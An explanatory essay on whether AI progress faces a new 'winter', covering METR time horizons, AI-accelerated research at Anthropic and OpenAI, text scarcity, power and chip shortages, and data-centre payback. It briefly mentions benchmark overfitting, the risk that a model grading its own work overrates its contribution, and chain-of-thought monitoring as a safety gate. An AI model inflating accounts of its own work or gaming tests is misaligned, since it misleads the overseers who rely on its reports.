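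### Work that a computer can't mark

Epoch tested AI models on its own employees' regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

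METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to measure how fast models are improving.

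Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate usefulness partly because test designers choose work that is easy to grade, and partly because developers train their models for the tests. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes a similar gap in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he says solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wants. Most of the feedback he collected was negative.

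### Is succeeding half the time good enough?

Gary Marcus made two of the best-known objections to METR's graph in May 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours. He called a 50% success rate a low bar, since the main problem with generative AI has been reliability, and pointed out that the graph covers only software tasks. He also warned against assuming that early growth will continue at the same rate. He calls this the trillion-pound baby fallacy, because a baby that doubles its weight in four months will not keep doing so until college.

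On reliability, METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It expects higher thresholds to follow the same trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates on its benchmark. OpenAI's workplace figures give some reason to doubt that this pattern holds outside the benchmark.

A reader of Marcus's post gave a more useful answer: the value of 50% depends on who checks the work. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its 12-hour tasks. It saves six hours per task on average, so, ignoring its running cost, it is worth using if a person can check each result in less than six hours. A programmer with a good set of tests might need twenty minutes. A company that sends the output straight to customers can't check it first, so half of those customers would get bad work.

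METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, though the time horizons there can be much longer or shorter. It also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. There is some evidence of reliable work outside programming. In IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and financial reports correctly on all five attempts. It missed the other 37.5% at least once, so its work would still need supervision.

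METR and Marcus disagree less than they appear to about whether the trend will continue. METR fits an exponential because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, but it acknowledges that a curve that later levels off would look the same early on.

### Why the gap matters for a winter

Expert systems and the 1954 Georgetown translation program also did well in demonstrations on narrow problems that their builders had chosen. Both attracted funding after those demonstrations but proved disappointing in daily use.

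Today METR's graph plays some of the same role. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Wall Street investors study it for signs that the boom is speeding up or slowing down, and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that the curve keeps rising. If the companies plan for agents that can reliably do a week of work, but customers get agents that can reliably do 15 minutes of work, the companies will have invested too much, even though the technology is improving.

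How serious the overshoot is depends on the kind of work customers want done. For work that is easy to check, as much programming is, the 50% horizon matters most, and at OpenAI it has been growing almost as fast as optimists would like. Customers need the 80% horizon or something stricter when mistakes are expensive or hard to spot, and for that work the gap may still be widening. A better general model can improve many customers' agents at once, so today's gap should be easier to close than the one that made expert systems fail, provided that developers can afford to keep training new models while customers wait.

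## Can AI speed up its own development?

Digital Equipment Corporation's expert systems saved the company money, but they did little to help anyone build new ones. No earlier wave of AI had a product that did a measurable share of the field's research. Anthropic and OpenAI now use their models to write code, run experiments and monitor training runs.

If AI makes research faster or cheaper, developers might keep up the pace of progress without multiplying their budgets so quickly. That could reduce the risk of another winter by offsetting the diminishing returns from extra computation.

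### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration* on 5 November. According to METR's account, reproduced in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training computation and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, code output, staff surveys and spending on agents. It also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

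METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. An earlier Anthropic estimate, which excluded the newest internal models, was about 1.7. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

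METR gives two reasons why the estimate could be too high. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. But some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data.

METR did not expect this result. It explains that returns diminish and progress depends on growing computation, so a marked speed-up would probably need a large increase in some other input (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

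Readers can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. His reasons are plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

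METR seems to have assessed Anthropic's claims independently. In an August document, Anthropic wrote that AI did not yet make its research twice as fast, Benzinga (2026) reported. METR read both the public and private versions and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models.

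### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to its use of AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and the causes simply add up, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. If its pace is only 1.3 times what it was, then at the same 80% share AI is adding about a quarter of the old pace.

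AI's contribution also grew over the year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, though it is confident that training computation did not start growing faster. One possibility, suggested by nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic had just begun large-scale reasoning training.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains from AI. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

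In a 2025 trial summarised in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, METR had already shown how wrong such impressions can be. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 programming tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown figure is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

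Another objection is that Anthropic just built a bigger model. Its Mythos models are larger than the earlier Opus models, and a larger model requires more chips, which faster coding does not supply. A single jump in size could make a steady trend look like an acceleration.

In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) tested this by redrawing METR's graph in several ways. A jump alone doesn't fit the data, but a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one fits quite well. METR's statement about computation may not rule out this reading, since computation could jump once without growing faster afterwards.

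Even the sceptical reading includes a real but smaller speed-up. dprkay guesses that Anthropic moved at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. dprkay also notes that two of the 11 researchers quoted by METR mentioned hiring as a major cause, and that the error bars are so wide that the whole pattern could be noise.

OpenAI, by contrast, attributes only a smaller part of the 2026 fall in its pretraining loss to automation. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, its researchers also told the company that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Safety and post-training staff credited people with all of the main ideas. Some pretraining researchers had developed solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

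Both accounts can be right, because OpenAI was explaining pretraining loss, while METR was measuring finished models, which also benefit from reinforcement learning. An AI system can also speed up research a good deal by carrying out other people's ideas.

### What share of the research does AI do?

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and graded the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates.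 No area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for measuring how much AI R&D work is led by AI, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If a model overrated its own contribution, the 26% figure would be too high. The rise from February to August should be more reliable than the figure itself if the grading stayed the same.

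A share of work is also not a speed-up. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the connection:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the whole process would run only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the other 74%. To double the overall pace, AI would also have to make the 64% of the work where it collaborates about 1.6 times as fast. (This treats shares of work as shares of time.) If METR is right about the doubling, most of the benefit probably comes from AI assisting people, which is also what Anthropic's staff told METR.

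The law also explains why bottlenecks move. The Decoder reported that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code.

Code output is another possible measure. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic wrote that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, still argues that coding agents have probably more than doubled what each researcher gets done. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his argument.

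In a simple economic model where coding accounts for a third of a researcher's output, eight times as much code doubles that output if all the code is useful, because 8^(1/3) is 2. If half of the code is padding, useful code grows only fourfold and output grows by a factor of about 1.6.

### When ideas get harder to find

Economists have a general reason to expect the boost from AI's help with research to fade. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that research effort had risen steeply across many fields while progress per researcher had fallen. In their best-known example, doubling the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate because the industry kept adding researchers.

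A simple growth equation captures the argument:

g = k × R / A^b

- g is the growth rate of the technology, such as the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.
- A is the level the technology has already reached.
- R is research effort, including any done by AI.
- b is how fast ideas get harder to find as A rises.
- k is a constant.

If research effort R stays the same, growth slows as A rises. But better AI can do more research. Suppose the number of human researchers is fixed and AI makes total research effort grow in proportion to A^h. The equation becomes g = k × A^(h − b). Growth speeds up if h is greater than b, holds steady if they are equal, and slows if h is smaller.

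As an illustration, suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 50% more research than the last, and the first takes 12 months.

| Effect of AI on research effort | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 41 |
| Rises 20% with each doubling | 12 months | 15 | 19 | 23 |
| Rises 50% with each doubling | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Doubles with each doubling | 12 months | 9 | 7 | 5 |
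| Doubles once, then stops rising | 12 months | 9 | 14 | 20 |

The last row is the most useful for interpreting METR's result. A one-time gain in research effort speeds up progress for a while, but rising difficulty cancels the gain before the third doubling ends. Someone measuring progress during the second doubling would see a clear acceleration but couldn't tell from the pace alone whether it would last. Forecasts that extend the recent speed-up into 2027 assume that AI's help will keep growing.

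AI's contribution to its own development appears to be growing. The share of work led by Claude rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and the productivity gain staff reported doubled. But nobody has a good estimate of how fast AI research is getting harder. For chips, the number of researchers needed for each doubling rose 18-fold over about twenty doublings, or roughly 15% per doubling, and AI might well improve fast enough to offset a rise like that. Progress in AI algorithms may get harder more quickly, especially if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, much of the past gain came from a few ideas that help only at large scale.

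### Experiments need computing time

Researchers can't test most AI ideas without training a model, which takes chips. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, an AI system that did everything else instantly could at most double the project's speed. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, researchers seem to need to work about eight times as fast to double overall progress, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. If progress scales with the cube root of working speed, as those numbers suggest, researchers working four times as fast would make progress about 1.6 times as fast.

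The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company warned that the supply of computing power may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. Better algorithms can ease the shortage by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. They help less with ideas that look unimpressive in small tests, because researchers have to try those at large scale.

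METR looked for limits at Anthropic in algorithms, data, training computation and computation for experiments, and saw no evidence that any of them would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. Twelve months is short compared with the years it can take to build a data centre.

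Using AI agents for research costs money. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at customer prices, 62% more than in September. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, though the real cost to OpenAI is presumably lower. The agents also need chips that could otherwise run experiments or serve customers. A company short of money would therefore have to limit its use of the agents.

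OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. By that rough estimate, a team with agents and 70% of its chips does about as well as a team with all its chips and no agents. That would be valuable in a downturn, but training costs at the frontier have been rising 3.5-fold a year, and growth at that rate would make up for a 30% cut in less than four months.

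## Could data, chips, power or politics stop the growth?

Better algorithms and AI assistance reduce the resources needed for each step of progress, but developers still need text and chips for training, and electricity to run the chips. Text was the first of these that researchers expected to run out.

### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the stock of public human writing with the growing size of training datasets. Its first version forecast that developers would run short of high-quality text in 2026. When Fortune (2024) covered the revised study, the predicted shortage was two to eight years away, and developers had learned to train on the same text more than once.

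Villalobos and colleagues start their revised estimate with Google's index, which they put at 250 billion pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each figure, their central estimate is 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They assume that only 10–40% of this text is good enough to use, but that training on the good part repeatedly is worth three to five times as much as a single pass. With both adjustments, they put the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens.

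The largest known datasets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, and dataset size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, datasets would reach 300 trillion tokens in about three and a half years. The study's fuller calculation gives a median date of 2028 and a range from 2026 to 2032. New writing wouldn't delay this much, because the stock of human-written text grows by at most 10% a year. The blog Data Stewards concludes from such projections that the AI boom may depend on a limited supply of data.

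The text shortage has not stopped progress so far. The year in the original forecast is almost over, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than in the years before. Developers also used less text than the forecast assumed, because they put so much effort into reinforcement learning. In the forecast, text runs out when someone trains a model with about 5 × 10^28 operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which requires at most about 18 trillion tokens by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

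The largest runs are presumably bigger. If they now use around 10^27 operations (a guess) and grow fivefold each year, they would exhaust the text in early 2029. Many developers also overtrain, giving a smaller model extra text so that it is cheaper to run. With moderate overtraining, the text would run out about a year earlier.

### Getting more from the same text

A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) deliberately produced this problem by limiting models to 200 million tokens. With standard methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

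They then increased weight decay, a setting that pushes a model's parameter values toward zero, to as much as 30 times the usual level. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Together, these changes matched the best result of the standard method with about a fifth of the data. Running several models for every answer would be expensive, but a single small model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

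If this worked at full scale, it would delay the shortage by a little under two years, since datasets grow 2.4-fold a year. But the largest datasets of 2024 were about 75,000 times bigger than the one in this experiment.

Running short of text may also hurt large models more than the standard scaling law predicts. In the Chinchilla formula, the penalty for too little data, B/D^b, doesn't depend on the size of the model. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on limited text and found that the penalty grew with size. They also tried hiding random words during training, which makes memorisation harder. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Datasets grow by that much in less than four months.

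Another option is to have models write the text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of doing this by training more than 1,000 models. At larger data budgets, training on a mix of one-third model-rewritten web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than training on ordinary pages alone. Rewritten pages alone were no better than ordinary ones, and model-written textbooks alone were clearly worse. A high share of synthetic text also worked less well for larger models.

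Rewriting therefore extends the supply of human text but doesn't replace it. Frontier developers may also see smaller gains. The comparison used unfiltered web pages, so some of the benefit probably came from tidying up bad writing, which these developers already remove.

Villalobos and colleagues also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. That is no longer an absurd sum for this industry, but finding ten million good writers would be hard.

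Developers have instead paid for reinforcement-learning tasks. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on practice environments in the following year. That is about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so the price of tasks is unlikely to stop a leading developer. Kourabi and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis attribute the major capability gains of late 2025 to more computation for reinforcement learning. But tasks substitute well for text only where a computer can check the answer, and it can't do that in law, management or most writing.

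Most of these remedies use extra computation to make up for missing text, so they make the supply of chips and electricity more important.

### Chips waiting for power, and data centres waiting for chips

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Their use rose 17% that year, while global electricity demand rose 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency's November outlook, covered in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), projects that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase.

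In April, the IEA expected AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, or about 25% a year, after a 50% rise in 2025. Growth of 25% a year is fast for an electricity system but slow for AI. If chips also do 50% more computation per unit of electricity each year, the world's AI computing would grow about 1.9-fold annually, whereas the computation used in the largest training runs has been growing fivefold. Leading developers can increase their computing faster than the world total only while their share of it keeps rising.

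The IEA expects four shortages to hold back construction:

- Grid connections are slow. New transmission lines can take three to five times as long as a renewable power plant, which takes one to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*.
- Memory chips are scarce. In April, the IEA expected the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027.
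- Advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a single unit, is also short of capacity.
- Power equipment is hard to get. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025.

Data centres also have to compete for electricity with electric vehicles, air conditioning and industry, whose needs are growing too (IEA, *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, 2026).

The clearest sign that power is already holding projects back is that American developers are planning their own gas-fired plants. This avoids waiting for a grid connection, but it is costly because a reliable supply requires 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. Turbines are also scarce. By April, about a fifth of these projects had started clearing land or building. The IEA thinks on-site gas could power 15–27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. Tom's Hardware reports that the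 total capacity of data centres of all kinds, now 120 gigawatts, should double by the end of the decade, so on-site gas could cover at most about a quarter of the addition.

But shortages haven't stopped construction. The IEA follows 93 large AI sites by satellite, and their estimated capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in the two years to September 2026. It should reach about 50 when the sites are finished. The remaining 33 gigawatts, at sites that companies have already started, would use about 290 terawatt-hours a year if it ran continuously. That is three quarters of the increase in electricity use that the IEA expects from AI by 2030.

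Many other plans will fail. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, proposed data centres would need far more power than the grids can support at peak demand, and the IEA says that not all of them will be built. Many cancellations there would be weak evidence of an AI winter, since some of the projects never had a realistic chance of getting power.

Physical shortages could even make an AI winter less likely, because a company that can't get a grid connection can't build as far ahead of demand. But shortages still hurt a company that has already borrowed money for chips it can't switch on.

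### How much would slower computing slow AI?

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how much a slowdown in computing would delay progress in METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon depends on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that efficiency improves only through experiments, which also need computation. A company that slows its purchases of chips therefore both trains smaller models and discovers fewer improvements to its algorithms.

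If computation grows steadily and developers split it between training and experiments in fixed proportions, the model reduces to:

growth in time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth in computation

- e is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more training computation, with the algorithms unchanged.
- r is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to the computation spent on experiments.

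If e and r stay constant, halving the growth rate of computation halves the growth rate of the time horizon. To test whether e is constant, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family used nearly the same algorithms at every size. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose in roughly a straight line with computation, and e was about 0.45. The line flattened slightly at the top, which could mean returns diminish.

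They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth in computing slows from about 2028. Models reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Distant milestones are delayed the most because more of the progress towards them must come after the slowdown. If returns diminish, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

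The assumption that only computation improves algorithms is the weakest part of the model. Adding human researchers changes little, because halving the growth of computation then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model excludes the possibility that AI systems doing research could speed up progress without more chips, and evidence since 2025 suggests that the model is missing something. METR's estimate of the time horizon's doubling time has fallen from seven months to 3.6. According to the model, computation should have started growing almost twice as fast, but METR is confident that training computation at Anthropic did not. Reinforcement learning, AI assistance or errors in measuring long tasks could explain the difference.

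The forecast dates are therefore out of date. METR's latest models already handle tasks of about a working week, and a month's work is only two doublings away. The proportional rule is still a useful guide to what a slowdown might cost. The table applies it to both doubling times:

| Yearly growth in computation | Doubling time, starting from 7 months | Doubling time, starting from 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
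| 5-fold, the recent rate for training | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 2.5-fold, the recent rate for all AI chips sold | about 12 months | about 6 months |
| 1.9-fold, the electricity-based illustration | about 18 months | about 9 months |

Even in the last row, time horizons would grow substantially every year, so capabilities would not stall. But the slowdown could still ruin a company that had borrowed money expecting the recent pace to continue.

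If computation stopped growing, progress would slow gradually, according to the model. Researchers would keep running experiments on the chips they had, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last. A fall in funding could therefore stall progress, whereas in the usual account of an AI winter the stall comes first.

### Opposition to data centres

Communities near proposed data centres have increasingly opposed them, and many residents blame data centres for higher electricity bills. The IEA's November analysis doesn't yet find a clear relationship between growth in data-centre capacity and electricity prices. A data centre that uses spare grid capacity and covers its share of the costs can lower everyone's bills, but if the grid needs upgrading and all customers share the cost, their bills go up.

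Residents in some places therefore have reason to worry, but regulators can address much of the problem by making data centres pay for the upgrades they need. The IEA also suggests connecting data centres to the grid faster if they agree to use less power when it is strained. Neither measure addresses complaints about pollution. The agency expects emissions from the coal and gas used to power data centres to rise 70% by 2030.

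A local ban or long moratorium can stop one project, but the developer can usually try elsewhere with some delay. Opposition would have to spread across many regions or become national policy to slow the whole industry as much as a shortage of memory chips does. It could spread, since the IEA reports that people are also increasingly worried about AI's effects on jobs and society, and paying for grid upgrades won't settle those concerns.

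International politics could cut supplies more suddenly. Governments have restricted trade in some of the minerals and batteries that data centres need, and a few producers, notably in China, supply critical materials for power equipment. Attackers have also targeted data centres in conflict zones.

Regulation of the models themselves has put less pressure on growth. Several recent state laws require developers to describe their safety practices publicly, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026. This takes staff time but hardly affects how much computation a developer can use. A rule that delayed releases would matter more, because the developer would have paid for a finished model that it couldn't yet earn anything from. Anthropic argues for further policy by citing the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the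 possibility that automated AI research will make all of these worse.

### Limits that developers choose

Some of the people building AI want to limit how fast it develops. Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that leading developers agree on a first limit, defined by pretraining loss "and other measurements", and on a specific safety achievement that would allow them to go beyond it. His example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The developers would then set another limit.

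Pachocki's reason is that AI could soon make discoveries in pretraining as quickly as it has in mathematics, possibly from 2027. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but not enough for developers to safely make full use of the faster progress in pretraining. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models with a loss of 0.68–0.70 before anyone uses them. At OpenAI's recent pace, they may have only months to do so.

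Kaplan's objection to using loss alone looks easy to resolve, because Pachocki had already allowed for other measurements. Comparing companies is harder, but Microsoft's result on OpenAI's test suggests it can be done.

Enforcement is the more serious problem. A developer that stops at the limit loses customers to any competitor that doesn't, and every developer needs the income to pay for its data centres. The proposal also depends on safety researchers reaching the milestone. If they failed for several years, a pause that everyone expected to be short would become long.

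A slowdown of this kind would not by itself be an AI winter. Officials cut funding in the earlier winters because they doubted the research would achieve enough, whereas these developers would hold back out of concern that it would achieve too much. Interest would probably stay high, customers would keep using existing models, and developers could put more of their research budgets into safety and efficiency. The Mansfield Amendment is a closer precedent. It restricted research funding for reasons unrelated to how well AI worked, and it did not cause a winter.

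This time, much of the money depends on expectations of growth. The IEA warned in April that data-centre investment had become too large for companies to fund from their own balance sheets, so the pace of construction depends on what investors expect to earn. Investors who had paid for chips to train the next generation of models might not care why a developer had postponed the training. Developers could use some of those chips to serve customers, but only if there was enough demand at a profitable price. If there wasn't, investors might withdraw, and research budgets might shrink along with construction. The pause would lead to a winter if people lost interest in the meantime and investors stayed away after developers lifted the limit.

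## Can AI revenue pay for the build-out?

Companies that build data centres have to earn the money back before the chips inside become obsolete. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, up from the about $640 billion they planned in January. In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

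Published spending totals vary because they cover different companies. Mint's *AI revenues are growing fast, but not fast enough* gives $900 billion for America's biggest technology companies, rising to $1.4 trillion in 2027. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, an account of a mid-2026 study by the research firm Exponential View, gives $848 billion for hyperscalers and neoclouds combined. It attributes about $535 billion of that to AI, since the companies would have spent the rest anyway had their earlier spending trend continued.

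### The build-out as a share of GDP

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of one 200-megawatt campus for training AI at about $8.2 billion. American projects that developers have announced or planned would add up to 200 gigawatts by 2032, a thousand times that capacity, and would cost $8.2 trillion. Spread over eight years, that is about 2.8% of GDP a year. Peck (2026), in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*, reports that by September the estimate had risen to $10.3 trillion, or 3.6% of GDP a year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also uses 3.6% but gives different figures for the past.

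| Build-out | Van Nieuwerburgh, March draft | Parekh |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Railways | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% | not given |
| Electrification | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Van Nieuwerburgh's figures are averages over whole periods, such as 1865 to 1890 for the railways. Parekh calls his figures peaks, but that looks wrong at least for AI, because Axios's chart shows 3.6% as a yearly average.

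The research firm TS Lombard estimates that AI and data centres will take about 2% of American GDP in 2026, according to *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026). This estimate is lower than the other AI figures because it covers a single year, while they average in plans that run to 2032. By this measure, AI spending is still slightly below the railway average. It will exceed that average by a wide margin only if developers build most of what they have announced, which the IEA doubts.

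Railways last for decades, but about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing hardware, which has a much shorter useful life. AI investment therefore has to earn its money back much sooner than railway investment that took the same share of GDP.

### A simple payback calculation

A company that buys a data centre spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use the equipment, and each year's share is called depreciation. If the four hyperscalers write off $700 billion evenly over six years, depreciation comes to about $117 billion a year.

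If the companies want a gross margin of 50%, the direct costs of the service can take only half of revenue. If depreciation were the only direct cost, they would need about $233 billion of revenue a year. Electricity is a direct cost too, so they would need more than that.

If the equipment lasts only three years, the required revenue doubles to $467 billion. This doubling overstates the effect of chip life, since buildings last longer than chips. The last column below treats two-thirds of the spending as computing hardware and writes off the rest over 14 years, the period Exponential View uses for buildings.

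| Life of the chips | Yearly revenue needed if everything lasts as long as the chips | Yearly revenue needed if buildings last 14 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $467 billion | $344 billion |
| 6 years | $233 billion | $189 billion |
| 8 years | $175 billion | $150 billion |

These figures cover only one year's purchases. If the companies spent $700 billion every year and wrote it off over six years, depreciation would reach $700 billion a year by the sixth year, and they would need $1.4 trillion in revenue a year to cover it. Mint roughly estimates that covering AI capital expenditure takes about $2.5 trillion in revenue a year, more than the whole technology industry earns now. At a 50% margin, that would cover $1.25 trillion of spending a year, slightly less than the companies plan for 2027.

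Nobody knows how long the chips will stay useful. Technology companies generally assume five or six years. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* suggests that a GPU may be profitable for only two to five years, because each new generation is so much better. But Business Engineer points out that Nvidia's T4 chips still earn a 42% gross rental yield after eight years. The hourly price of a one-year rental contract for an H100, a newer Nvidia chip, fell from $3.05 to $1.70 by mid-2025, then rose to $2.40.

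The rental evidence comes from a time of shortage, when customers will take whatever chips they can get. If supply overtook demand, the oldest chips would probably lose their customers first, because they do less work for the same electricity. Chips' useful lives could then shorten just as revenue was disappointing, so six years may be too long an assumption for a slump, even if it is reasonable in a boom.

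### The trillion-dollar gap

Two Stanford economists, Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, published a fuller calculation on Bernstein's blog, econjared. They looked at the same four hyperscalers plus Oracle and SpaceX, and estimated that the six have invested about $1.2 trillion in AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in AI revenue. They then worked out how much the companies would have to earn:

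1. They estimated each company's AI spending by removing other items, such as Amazon's warehouses.
2. They assumed that 60% of it went on equipment and 40% on buildings. Equipment lasts five or six years in their model, and buildings last 39.
3. They estimated AI revenue so far, including any growth that AI brought to older parts of the business.
4. They calculated how much future revenue would repay the investment after discounting, which counts later money for less because investors expect a return while they wait. At 10% a year, for example, $100 received in six years is worth about $56 today.

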